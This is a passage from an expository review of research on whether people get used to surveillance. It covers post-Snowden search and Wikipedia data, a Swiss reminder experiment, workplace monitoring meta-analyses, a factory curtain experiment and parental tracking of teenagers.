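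The effort each behaviour takes also matters. Someone who makes DuckDuckGo their default search engine only has to do it once and may keep using it without thinking about the NSA again, so a lasting rise in its use does not require people to stay worried. Using Tor takes continuing effort, and few people took it up.

The studies also cover different periods. Preibusch had only three weeks of data from before the leaks, too little to separate a reaction to them from the ordinary change between spring and summer, whereas Penney had seventeen months. Other events affected both studies' data. The war in Gaza inflated Penney's counts, a shutdown of the US government in October 2013 increased searches for "government", and criminals' misuse of Tor that September quadrupled its apparent number of users. Preibusch studied Americans, while Penney's counts include English-speaking readers worldwide,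 many of whom had less reason to fear an American agency, or fewer legal protections against it.

If the studies are all roughly right, public curiosity about surveillance faded within weeks, and few people protected themselves. A modest reluctance to read about certain topics seems to have lasted at least a year, though only one study followed it that long.

### The case against chilling effects

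Many lawyers doubt that chilling effects matter, or even exist. In February 2013, four months before the leaks, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*. It treated harms that arose from the plaintiffs' own fears as "self-inflicted". The legal scholar Leslie Kendrick has called the evidence for chilling effects "flimsy".

Penney's Princeton CITP post, *(Mis)conceptions About the Impact of Surveillance*, describes two further objections. Eric Posner of the University of Chicago argued that Americans had hardly become less political during twelve years of expanding surveillance. He found it hard to think of a period with such robust debate since the late 1960s, when the government was also spying on people. David Sklansky of Stanford pointed out that people share personal information online all the time, that employees keep writing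 email when their bosses monitor it, and that young people who grew up with these practices seem more expressive than earlier generations. He concluded that the threat to independent thought was not worth worrying about.

Mass surveillance may also deter people less than a police officer would. A driver may panic at the sight of a patrol car because it signals that the police could be interested in that driver in particular. Marthews and Tucker grant in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* that a programme covering everyone sends a weaker signal of this kind. In a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans, who had more reason than most to expect the government's attention, 89.1% reported no change in what they did online. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* suggests that respondents may have become used to surveillance or been reluctant to admit a change.

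Penney replies that the sceptics are looking for the world of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and dismiss anything subtler. He is right that lively public debate proves little. If people searched 5% less for a few hundred sensitive terms, nobody would notice it in the newspapers or on social media, and those who stopped searching could be the people with the most unusual questions. Sklansky's examples also differ from reading about car bombs, because they concern things that people want others to see or must do to keep their jobs.

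His other reply is weaker because it relies on people's predictions of their own behaviour. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney (2017) asked 1,212 American internet users how they would respond to several hypothetical threats. Their answers suggested that government surveillance and personal legal notices would deter them most, and younger people were more likely than older ones to say they would hold back. If they are right, growing up with surveillance has not stopped it from deterring younger people. But Penney had warned a year earlier that people tend to exaggerate their concern about privacy in surveys.

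The evidence after Snowden is therefore stronger against the claim that chilling effects are imaginary than against Sklansky's claim that they are too small to worry about. Whether they are worth worrying about depends on how large they are, how long they last and whom they affect, and a before-and-after comparison measures all three imprecisely. Randomised experiments, such as the one by Festic, Buchi and colleagues, can at least separate the effect of surveillance from the effects of other news.

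### What page counts leave out

Visit totals don't show whether the same people kept reading. Suppose 1,000 people each visit a page once in May, and the page gets 750 visits in July. It could be that 250 people stopped reading about the topic for good, or that 400 stopped and 150 newcomers who had never thought about the NSA started. If the total later climbed back to 1,000, that would be adaptation only if the original readers had got used to being watched, and the totals would be the same if other people had replaced them.

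We also can't tell from the counts where the missing readers went. Someone who tried to avoid surveillance by moving a sensitive search from Google to DuckDuckGo would drop out of Marthews and Tucker's data but learn about as much as before. This is less of a problem for the Wikipedia figures, because a reader who arrives through DuckDuckGo or Tor still adds a page view. But Penney acknowledges that people might have read the same material on another site.

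These data don't show how people felt, so a reader who skips an article out of dread counts the same as one who skips it without a thought. Learned safety is also hard to detect in them, and may have had little chance to develop. Penney found no sign that the authorities had punished anyone for reading Wikipedia, and that lack of punishment might have reassured people over time. But the surveillance was secret, so readers had little way of finding out what the NSA did with their data.

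In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (2025), Penney described his result as evidence that "tens of millions of people, maybe more" were being deterred from informing themselves. His Wikipedia figures cannot establish an effect that large. Even if the earlier growth would have continued, his estimates without the Hamas article imply about 18 million missing views up to August 2014, and one person can account for many views. Reaching tens of millions of people requires assuming that readers also avoided many other pages. His counts stop in August 2014, so it is unknown whether readers later returned to the pages he studied.

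## A six-week experiment with repeated reminders of surveillance

In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) randomized when each participant read about surveillance, whereas the Snowden disclosures reached everyone at once. They repeated the reminders over six weeks, so they could test whether people started getting used to them.

### How the experiment worked

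The 827 participants came from a YouGov panel and were representative of German-speaking Swiss internet users by age, gender and education. In September and October 2023, they received 19 prompts on their phones or computers, each with a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. There was a 70% chance that both the notification and the article mentioned dataveillance; otherwise, neither did. For example, one ordinary article covered a new abortion ban in US states, while the version with the reminder described women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that their data could be used in connection with the ban.

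Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel sharing their opinion about the topic on an online service they liked. They also said whether they felt comfortable searching for sensitive information about it, and those who said yes had to paste in a link to what they found. For some topics, they either answered a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, or said they did not feel comfortable answering it online. The researchers told participants that the study was about reading news online.

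Each person served as their own control, because reminders were assigned at random for each person at every prompt, and almost everyone saw some articles with reminders and some without. Suppose a cautious participant averages 1.9 for sharing opinions after reminders and 2.1 after ordinary articles, while an outspoken one averages 3.9 and 4.1. The reminder lowers each person's average by 0.2. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in temperament, and random assignment ensures that reminders do not systematically fall on the most awkward topics or in the last weeks.

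Companies and governments presumably collected as much data about participants on days without a reminder as on days with one, so the experiment measures the effect of being reminded of surveillance, rather than of surveillance itself. It also had no group that went without reminders for all six weeks, because the researchers considered one unfeasible. If Monday's reminder still bothers someone on Thursday, it lowers that person's answers on Thursday whether or not that day's article contains another reminder. Comparing days with and without reminders therefore measures only the added effect of the newest one.

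### What one reminder did

After a reminder, comfort with sharing opinions was 0.17 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21). The odds of feeling comfortable were 13% lower for searching and 23% lower for disclosing personal information. If someone had a 60% chance of feeling comfortable with each activity without a reminder, their chance after one would be about 57% for searching and 54% for disclosing personal information.

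These effects are small. Women were 0.36 points less comfortable than men with sharing opinions, twice the effect of a reminder. Older and less educated participants were also less comfortable with sharing opinions and searching. Festic and colleagues found no sign that reminders affected any of these groups more than others, but their statistical models of such differences within individuals did not work for searching and disclosing.

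The researchers estimate that the effect of a reminder on sharing opinions varied from person to person, from about −0.50 to +0.17. If these effects follow the bell curve that their model assumes, roughly one person in six was as comfortable sharing opinions after a reminder as before, or more comfortable. They call this a "warming effect" and suggest that some people respond to a threat to their freedom by asserting that freedom.

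It is less clear how the reminders worked. In theory, they make people feel more watched, which makes them hold back. But agreement with statements such as "My every move is watched online" rose by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Participants may have had little room to feel more watched, since they already averaged 3.69 without a reminder. The articles may also have taught them about a specific danger. Someone who has just read about women deleting period-tracking apps knows what could go wrong with that topic and that other people are being careful, so they could hold back on it without feeling more watched in general.

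In the following spring, 33 of the participants discussed the study in focus groups. They had not guessed its purpose, and most had not noticed any difference between the articles. All of them said they adjusted what they did online. Some thought they held back more in everyday life than in the study, because they trusted the university. Festic and colleagues conclude that their study probably underestimated the chilling effect. That is plausible, but the participants said this at the university, to researchers who had just shown them their own results. The researchers had also planned separate groups for unaffected people but report finding none, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate that implies one in six.

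The effect could well be larger where people have more to fear. In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) found that perceived surveillance discouraged people in Kazakhstan from expressing political views. In the experiment (described in an earlier version by Karpa, 2025), 5,025 people saw a reminder of government surveillance, an assurance of privacy or neither before they answered sensitive questions. The Swiss design is more useful here because a single reminder cannot show how people would react to repeated ones.

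### Did the reminders lose their effect?

Comfort with sharing opinions rose by 0.0127 points per prompt, or about 0.23 points from the first prompt to the last. That is more than a reminder took away, so it is tempting to conclude that people got used to surveillance. But a general rise doesn't show that the reminders weakened. The difference is easiest to see in an equation:

comfort = the person's own level + b₁ × reminder + b₂ × prompt number + b₃ × (reminder × prompt number) + error

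"Reminder" is 1 if the article mentioned dataveillance and 0 if it didn't. b₁ is the effect of a reminder at the start, b₂ is the general trend, and b₃ is how much the effect of a reminder changes with each prompt. Suppose comfort starts at 2.50 after ordinary articles and 2.33 after reminders. If it ends at 2.73 and 2.56, comfort has risen by 0.23, but a reminder still lowers it by 0.17 and b₃ is zero. If it ends at 2.73 after both, reminders no longer lower comfort and b₃ is positive. Habituation to the reminders therefore requires a positive b₃, regardless of the general trend.

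The published models do not include b₃. Festic and colleagues used the prompt number only to allow for a general trend, and the interactions they report are with age, gender and education. Their estimate of −0.17 is therefore an average over the six weeks. The effect could have stayed at −0.17 throughout, or it could have begun at −0.34 and faded to zero.

Their data could distinguish these two cases. The standard error of the average effect is 0.02, so an estimate from half the prompts would have a standard error of about 0.03, and the halves would have to differ by about 0.08 to be statistically distinguishable. This rough calculation suggests that the study is large enough to detect the change if the effect disappeared by the fourth week, but probably not if it shrank by a quarter.

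Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance*, used the same data to study how chilling effects change over time. They too entered reminders and time as separate predictors, and left more detailed models for later. Comfort with sharing opinions rose, comfort with disclosing information fell, and comfort with searching showed no trend in their regression. They took the rise to mean that people recover quickly between reminders, and the fall to mean that the reminders' effects accumulate. But neither result tests the theory if a rise counts as recovery and a fall counts as accumulation.

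It is also unclear what else produced the trends. Participants may have come to trust the researchers, a kind of learned safety, but then they should have become more willing to answer the researchers' personal questions, and they became less willing. Boredom doesn't fit well either. Participants who said they were uncomfortable searching didn't have to find a link, so bored participants should have said this more often over time, but comfort with searching did not change significantly. Without a group that never saw reminders, we can't tell which of these trends would have happened anyway.

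### How reminders could add up

Odermatt and colleagues took the idea of accumulation from *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022). On this theory, a society has a normal level of uninhibited communication online. When a data scandal reminds people of dataveillance, they start to think that what they do online could harm them, and uninhibited communication drops. It soon recovers most of the way, and Büchi and colleagues cite Preibusch's finding that interest in privacy was short-lived after Snowden. But the recovery may be incomplete, and a new scandal can interrupt it. The closer together the scandals come, the further communication falls. The idea is loosely based on research on how excitement left over from one experience, such as physical exercise, intensifies the emotional reaction to the next.

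A simple model shows how much the timing can matter. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let uninhibited communication be 100, and let each reminder reduce it by a. The loss then fades exponentially with a time constant τ, so that a × e^(−t/τ) is left after t days. If reminders come every T days, then just after a reminder the total loss is

a + a × e^(−T/τ) + a × e^(−2T/τ) + …

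The first term is the new reminder, the second is what remains of the previous one, and so on. After many reminders this sum approaches a/(1 − e^(−T/τ)). With a = 10 and τ = 10 days, it gives:

| Days between reminders (T) | Loss just before a reminder | Loss just after it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 10 |
| 14 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 29 | 39 |
| 1 | 95 | 105 |

Participants in the Swiss experiment received a reminder about every three days. In the model, someone reminded that often is down 10 after the first reminder, 17 after the second and 23 after the third, and comes within 5% of the maximum loss in four weeks. Each reminder has the same effect on someone who reads about a scandal every two months, but that person loses 10 and recovers almost completely before the next one.

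The loss levels off at 39 even though nobody in the model habituates. A researcher who saw only that plateau could easily mistake it for adaptation. If the reminders stopped, the loss would fall to about 14 after ten days and 2 after thirty. This prediction is more optimistic than that of Büchi and colleagues, who also expect each shock to leave some permanent damage. That damage would keep growing with every shock.

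The result in the last row of the table is impossible, because people cannot lose more than all of their uninhibited communication. Yet daily reminders are realistic. In *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition*, Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026) count cookies and personalised content among the everyday things that remind people of dataveillance. Since people who see these every day still communicate online, the effect of each everyday reminder must be much smaller than 10, fade much faster than in the model, or weaken with repetition.

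Suppose that reminders are repeated every three days and each causes a loss 10% smaller than the one before. The combined loss climbs to 23 by the fifth reminder, but is down to about 8 by the nineteenth. The effects of reminders can therefore accumulate at first and then shrink as people habituate, and a study that ended after two weeks would detect only the accumulation.

### How well the data fit

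If the effects of reminders accumulate as in the basic model, comfort should fall during the study and then level off. People who happened to receive more reminders should also be less comfortable on average. Festic and colleagues checked this by relating each person's average comfort to the share of their prompts that carried a reminder. They treat the result as a correlation rather than a causal effect. The last column gives the estimated difference in average comfort between receiving a reminder with every prompt and receiving none.

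| Comfort with | Trend over the six weeks | Difference with total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing opinions | rose | −0.42 points (p = 0.11) |
| Searching | no significant trend | −0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.03) |
| Disclosing information | fell | −0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.39) |

None of the three outcomes shows both signs of accumulation. Disclosing fell over time, but people who got more reminders did not disclose significantly less. People who got more reminders did search significantly less (p = 0.03), but searching did not fall over time. That p-value is fairly weak evidence when it is the only significant result out of three.

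These results do not rule out accumulation, because participants received similar numbers of reminders. Nearly four in five of those who answered all 19 prompts would get between 11 and 15 reminders by chance. The estimate of −0.42 for sharing opinions is about 2.5 times the immediate effect of a reminder, as one would expect if reminders had lasting effects. In the model with reminders every three days, the ratio is between three and four over a study of this length. But the confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to +0.1, so it is compatible with strong accumulation, no accumulation, and no effect of total exposure. A future study could test this far better by giving some people two reminders in six weeks and others fifteen.

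A more direct test would be to check whether a reminder at one prompt lowered comfort at the next, which is possible because the lottery decided every prompt separately. The difference in comfort would show how much of the effect remains after two or three days, and so give an estimate of τ. The published models don't include a term for a reminder at the previous prompt.

The sense of being watched fits the model best. It rose from 3.53 at the first prompt to 3.80 at the last, and the rise slowed over time. But participants had to say at every prompt, with or without a reminder, whether someone was watching their every move online. Being asked this 19 times might make anyone feel more watched. Participants also became more comfortable sharing opinions over the same weeks, so feeling more watched evidently did not always make them more reticent.

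The little evidence that covers longer periods suggests that people keep holding back. Büchi and colleagues describe a 2014 survey in which 26% of Norwegians had decided against signing an online petition because they were unsure how their data might be used later, and 27% said they would be more careful with their searches if the intelligence services monitored everyday internet use. The results were very similar in 2019, a year after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. One would expect clearly higher figures in 2019 if the effects of scandals accumulated strongly, and lower ones if people simply got used to dataveillance. However, these percentages measure how many people hold back, and would miss a change in how often they do it.

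In a survey of 898 Swiss internet users by Daoust-Braun and colleagues, those who were more aware of dataveillance and expected worse consequences generally reported holding back more. This link was no weaker among people who felt a strong need to communicate online or thought others expected it of them. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether a person's reluctance wears off over the years.

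### Teaching people about data collection

Reminders usually come with little explanation. Stubenvoll and Binder (2023), in *Is knowledge power?*, tested what happens when people learn more. They divided 500 students in Austria into three groups. One watched a video with facts about data collection, another watched a video with both facts and advice on protecting oneself, and a control group watched no video. About half of the students (252) also donated their browser histories, so the researchers did not have to rely entirely on self-reports.

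Both videos made students more concerned about privacy, and the one with advice also made them more confident that they could protect themselves. But neither led them to do more to protect their privacy. In their summary of the experiment, Festic and colleagues add that students who received only the facts showed less chilling over time. According to Daoust-Braun and colleagues, this result concerned what students reported about political topics.

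Knowing what companies collect may be less frightening than imagining it, and Festic and colleagues suggest that teaching people about dataveillance could reduce self-censorship. One self-reported result from a sample of mostly female students is weak support for this, and the experiment found no other effect on behaviour. It also isn't clear that the students felt safer. Learned safety should have made them less worried, but the video had made them more worried. Stubenvoll and Binder found tentative signs that privacy fatigue, a weariness with the subject, helps explain why the students did so little to protect themselves. Students who are worried, tired of the subject and no longer censoring themselves may be resigned.

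## Monitored workers

Six weeks is short compared with the years many employees spend under monitoring, and they can usually escape it only by changing jobs. If living with surveillance is enough for people to get used to it, these employees should be used to it.

### What employers record

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues) describes hospitals that track nurses by GPS, factories that monitor productivity with radio tags, and police who wear body cameras. Office software can analyse how long employees spend in meetings or on the phone and which of them influence their colleagues, according to *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022). For *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (2025), Siegel, König and Jörg surveyed 391 workers at 29 German firms.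 On average, the workers said their employer used 5.7 of the 15 kinds of monitoring listed.

In *It's Always a Losing Game*, Sum, Shi and Fox (2024) note that workers' data may reach customers, outside platforms and data brokers as well as managers, and that workers often have little means of finding out how anyone uses it to assess them.

### Stress and performance

Two teams have pooled the research on how monitoring affects workers. The first column below comes from the conference paper by Ravid and colleagues (73 samples, 17,512 people), and the second from the 2022 analysis by Siegel and colleagues (70 samples). Each figure is a correlation with monitoring, from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, followed by its 95% interval.

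| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Feeling that privacy is invaded | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) | not analysed |
| Counterproductive behaviour | not analysed | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

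The effects of monitoring on stress are small. Suppose an employer monitors half of its workers, and stress follows a bell curve in both halves. If the correlation between monitoring and stress were 0.19, a random monitored worker would be more stressed than a random unmonitored one about 61% of the time. With a correlation of 0.11 it would be 56%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

On average, monitoring doesn't seem to maintain or improve performance, though employers often justify it on those grounds. The conference paper found a small gain in workers' core tasks (0.11), but *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023), which extended the analysis to 94 samples and 23,461 workers, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Some workplaces may be exceptions. In the longitudinal data behind *The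 Invisible Eye*, employees handled calls better when their assessments were closer together.

Ravid and colleagues also conclude that monitoring increases stress whatever its form, but the conference paper's evidence is weaker for benevolent surveillance. Its stress estimate for monitoring meant for safety or administration was 0.16, about the same as for monitoring meant to judge performance. The 0.16 estimate came from four studies, and its interval ran from −0.04 to 0.37. No study of monitoring meant to help workers develop had measured stress. Safety monitoring may well be as stressful as the other kinds, but four studies are too few to establish that.

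Workers' attitudes depended more on how the employer monitored them. They were more favourable when the monitoring was more open (0.24) or gave workers more control (0.24), and less favourable when it was more invasive (−0.17). Only two studies had looked at openness and stress, too few for the researchers to pool. An employer who explains the monitoring may therefore reduce workers' resentment without reducing their stress.

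Feedback may be part of what makes monitoring stressful. In the 2022 analysis by Siegel and colleagues, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it did not. Feedback can contain criticism, which is stressful in itself, and it also reminds workers that the system is recording them.

### Does the stress fade?

Most studies of real workplaces measured stress only once, so they cannot show whether it was higher when the monitoring began. Ravid and colleagues list as an open question whether workers become more or less sensitive to monitoring over time.

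The 2022 analysis contains a hint that the stress of being monitored doesn't wear off quickly. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.00 in laboratory studies and 0.16 in workplaces. In one of the laboratory studies, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, while many of the employees had presumably been monitored for months or years. If the stress wore off quickly, one would expect less of it in workplaces. But employees can lose their jobs, and these higher stakes could hide a large decline in stress over time. The monitored jobs may also be more stressful for other reasons, since many of the workplace studies took place in call centres.

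Staff turnover can bias such comparisons in the other direction, as drop-outs can, if the workers who most dislike being watched leave first. At a Chinese phone factory that Bernstein (2012) describes in *The Transparency Paradox*, 6% of line operators left each month. If every operator were equally likely to leave, 48% of a group would remain after a year.

*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015), the longest study here, measured behaviour rather than stress. It used over three and a half years of data from 71 hospital units that gave staff electronic badges to record whether they cleaned their hands. The units started using the badges at different times, so the researchers could separate the badges' effect from general trends in hand hygiene.

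According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, staff used the sanitiser dispensers about 28 times a day per bed before the badges were introduced, and 46 times just after. Use kept rising until month 20, then fell back to its first-month level by the third year. The researchers calculated that it would take ten years of decline for use to return to its pre-badge level.

This may have been very slow habituation, or it may have been learned safety, if staff gradually found out that nobody acted on the data. The researchers warn that managers cannot simply "monitor and forget". In either case, anyone who studied only the first few months of a reaction that grows for more than a year and a half would misjudge it.

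Nine units later stopped monitoring individuals, and their hand hygiene fell below its level before the badges were introduced. The researchers suggest that monitoring had crowded out the staff's own motivation. The hospitals may also have dropped the badges where hygiene was already getting worse. But if the researchers are right, people who have come to behave well because they are watched may behave worse after the surveillance ends than they did before it began.

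### Purpose, participation and access to the data

Earlier laboratory experiments suggested that people react less badly to monitoring when they have a say in it. In their 2025 survey, Siegel and colleagues tested whether this holds in real firms. Across firms, each additional kind of monitoring was associated with 0.10 points more stress on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18), but had no clear relationship with job satisfaction or engagement.

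They expected this link to be weaker where workers thought the monitoring was meant to help them develop, where supervisors consulted their staff, or where the works council was influential. Works councils represent employees, and German employers must involve them when introducing monitoring. None of the three conditions reliably weakened the link. In firms where workers saw more of a developmental purpose, additional monitoring went with lower satisfaction. Firms whose workers considered the works council more influential also reported more monitoring.

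Participation may still help. With 29 firms, the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect, and councils may be most active where monitoring is already a problem. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the stated purpose may matter less in Germany because the law already protects employees. Still, the survey offers little evidence that a good purpose and some consultation are enough to make monitoring harmless.

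Who can see the data may matter more. Wolff, Niessen and colleagues (2025) gave 886 participants scenarios about monitoring at work. When managers could see the data, participants felt that their privacy was invaded more, were more anxious about evaluation and were less willing to accept the monitoring, according to *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring*, a summary from the researchers' university, FAU. Because participants were reacting to imagined workplaces, the results show what people object to at first, which may differ from what still bothers them after a year.

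### Human and algorithmic watchers

In four experiments, Schlund and Zitek (2024, *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*) found that people felt they had less autonomy when algorithms monitored them than when humans did. This is evidence against the idea that people might prefer software that no human supervises because they mainly fear what a manager will think of them.

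In one study, 157 students met on Zoom to brainstorm ideas for a theme park. A research assistant monitored some groups. The others saw a participant called "AI Technology Feed", which was really an account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone on attractions for the park. Students who thought an AI was monitoring them criticised the surveillance more and did worse at the task.

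A second laboratory experiment, with 117 students, made the two conditions more alike by showing only a name on the screen, and found the same differences. Students in the AI condition also felt less autonomy. Another 107 people, who recalled being monitored by both an AI and a person, reported less autonomy under the AI and more resistance to it. In the last experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They felt less autonomy under an algorithm and said they would resist it more, but these effects were weaker when the algorithm was meant to help them develop rather than to evaluate them.

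Schlund and Zitek think this is because people expect an algorithm to miss the context of what they do. They quote a student who tried to become "like a mannequin" during exams monitored by AI, for fear that the software would mistake an innocent movement for cheating. People tend to assume that a human watcher will understand their intentions, though they often overestimate how well.

They also cite experiments by Raveendhran and Fast, who found that people felt more autonomous when a behaviour-tracking system gave them feedback automatically than when a human did. Those systems were mostly for the users' own development. A fitness tracker that miscounts steps is only a nuisance if nobody else sees the count, but a bigger problem if an insurer uses it to set the wearer's premium. People may therefore prefer to be tracked by a machine when only they see the results, but by a human when the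 results can be used against them.

Each laboratory experiment took a single session, so none can show whether people's dislike of being monitored by algorithms lasts. It could weaken as people become more familiar with AI, or as the software gets better at taking context into account. It could also grow if people keep hearing about false accusations.

### Workarounds

Workers have long found ways round monitoring. Sum and colleagues cite studies of call-centre employees who left the line open after a customer had hung up, or pretended to be on a call. In their own study of 200 Reddit posts and ten interviews, workers complained to one another, obscured what they were doing, deliberately worked slowly or quit. The posts show the variety of tactics but not how common they are, since 70 of the posts came from the forum r/antiwork.

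At the Chinese phone factory, Bernstein found out what workers were hiding by placing three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary recruits for a month. Only three managers knew who they were. The factory was designed to let managers see everything, with clear views across floors as long as several football fields.

Experienced operators taught the students to work in quicker ways and to switch to the official method whenever a manager came near. A student judged one group's way of applying barcode stickers to be at least four times as fast as the official one. Coloured hats, meant to help workers find expertise, made managers easy to spot from a distance. When an important visitor came, a colleague led surplus workers away because the rules allowed only one person per station. The hourly output on one line's whiteboard always matched the target exactly.

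The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they had little financial reason to invent faster methods or to hide them. They told the students that explaining an improvement to management took too much effort and could get them into trouble. Bernstein observed that output fell when managers supervised a line.

Some of these operators had worked under observation for years and were still hiding. New recruits learned this from their colleagues, so the practice could outlast the people who started it. The cost of this avoidance would have appeared in lost output rather than in a survey of how the operators felt.

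### The curtain experiment

Bernstein returned intending to make the lines even more visible. But after engineers hung a curtain between two lines, an operator said the workers would be much more productive with curtains all the way around, so he tested her idea instead. He randomly chose two lines, each with a day and a night crew, and enclosed them with curtains for five months. The other 28 crews kept working in the open.

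The curtained crews' average output rose from 216.0 to 240.0 working devices an hour, while that of the other crews went from 219.1 to 218.2. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(240.0 − 216.0) − (218.2 − 219.1) = 24.9 devices an hour, or about 12%

Allowing for lasting differences between lines lowers this to around 15 devices, or 7%. A more cautious calculation, which uses one average for each crew before and one after, gives 21 devices, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 40. The benefit is therefore fairly well established, though its size is uncertain.

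The improvement probably wasn't just due to the excitement of taking part in something new. The night shift believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, yet night and day crews improved by similar amounts, and the curtained lines stayed ahead for the full five months.

The operators credited three changes about equally. They could fix small problems without drawing attention, try new methods before having to defend them, and work with fewer interruptions and less need to hide. The drop in interruptions means that part of the gain came from keeping visitors away, which has little to do with surveillance itself.

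With the curtain up, engineers could still follow each line's output electronically, and the workers even asked for a large screen inside the curtain showing their progress in real time. They evidently didn't mind having their results measured, but wanted to keep their methods private.

In the first week, the students counted 16 new methods that workers tried behind the curtain. Operators also learned one another's jobs, and one line had a list of English error messages translated so that its operators could fix simple faults themselves. Output rose but also became more variable, as one would expect if some of the experiments failed. After about a month, analysts noticed the improvement, and people came to see what the curtained lines were doing differently.

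This suggests that observation can discourage experiments even when the observer would welcome the results. The company, which Bernstein calls Precision, wanted better methods, but its suggestion boxes were empty. A new method usually looks like a mistake or a broken rule at first, and people may be unwilling to try one while they are being watched. Some keep experimenting in secret, but Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014) reports that under such conditions people sometimes stop experimenting altogether.

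One factory cannot show how much innovation a whole society would lose under surveillance. Assembly workers repeat the same task thousands of times a day, so they can quickly tell whether a change helps. Most political or scientific ideas can't be tested that quickly. But if workers hide harmless improvements, managers also know less about what is dangerous. Operators often wore only one protective glove, or cut the fingertips off their gloves, to work faster. When a customer visited, they passed the word along the line and everyone put on a full pair.

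## Monitoring by families, carers and schools

Parents, carers and schools usually watch people for those people's own good, and often know them well, whereas employers monitor workers largely for the company's benefit. Monitoring by families, carers and schools is therefore a test of whether good intentions are enough to make surveillance harmless.

### Teenagers and their parents

Tracking a teenager's phone has become normal. *Prevalence and Correlates of Digital Location Tracking Among Parents of Teenagers* covers 2,736 US families with children aged 14 to 17. In 2023 and early 2024, 76% of the parents had location tracking switched on, and 34% checked it daily. In *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances*, Boele, Bülow and Keijsers (2026) surveyed 525 Dutch parents, each with one child aged 11 to 18. About two thirds tracked the child's location,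 and almost all looked up marks, homework or bank balances online.

Most of the Dutch teenagers accepted this. About a quarter said location tracking was "not okay", but only 0.8% rejected all three kinds. Teenagers whose parents tracked them more often were not clearly more anxious, depressed or frustrated in their wish for autonomy. Not knowing how often they were tracked doesn't explain this, because when the teenagers later estimated how often their parents checked, those who got it wrong often guessed too high. Parents tracked location more in 2024 than in a smaller 2019 survey, and teenagers found it more acceptable.

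This rise in acceptance may not be adaptation, because the two surveys questioned different teenagers. A 14-year-old in 2024 may never have expected to go out untracked, so acceptance could have risen without anyone getting used to tracking. The finding on well-being comes from a single survey, which cannot distinguish teenagers who adapted from those who never minded.

### Worried parents watch more

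In the US survey, teenagers whose parents checked their location several times a day had markedly more behaviour problems. Constant checking might provoke bad behaviour, or parents might check more because their children keep getting into trouble (reverse causation). Parents' own fears can matter too, since the Dutch parents who tracked most tended to see the world as dangerous and to find uncertainty hard to bear.

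Studies that follow families over time can show which changes came first. *I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (2013) reports on 497 Dutch adolescents and both their parents over three years. When adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents knew less about their lives a year later. For mothers, felt invasion was linked to growing secrecy in the adolescents, which in turn was linked to the mothers knowing less. *Mind Your Own Business!*, a study of 309 Dutch families by Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues, found that felt invasion led to more conflict in later adolescence, but that conflict also affected how invaded adolescents felt.

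Even this kind of evidence can mislead, because some families are consistently more suspicious and secretive than others. In *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*, Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues tried to separate these lasting differences from changes within each teenager. They asked 244 Dutch adolescents how nosy their parents were and how much they hid from them, up to three times at three-month intervals.

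Adolescents who generally felt more invaded were also generally more secretive (correlation 0.65). But when adolescents were more secretive than usual for them, they felt less invaded three months later (standardised effects of −0.39 and −0.27 over the two intervals). Feeling more invaded than usual did not predict more secrecy later.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Anna scores 1.5 for secrecy and felt invasion, while Ben scores 3 for each. Ben then starts hiding more, which raises his secrecy score to 3.5, and three months later his felt invasion has fallen to 2.5. Ben is more secretive than Anna and feels more invaded than she does, but he feels less invaded than he did before he started hiding more.

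Ben's relief fits avoidance better than habituation, because he is now hiding more. His parents may also have backed off, but Dietvorst and colleagues asked only the adolescents, so they could not check this. Either way, the result weakens the claim that intrusive parents make their children secretive, because earlier studies had mostly mixed the two kinds of comparison.

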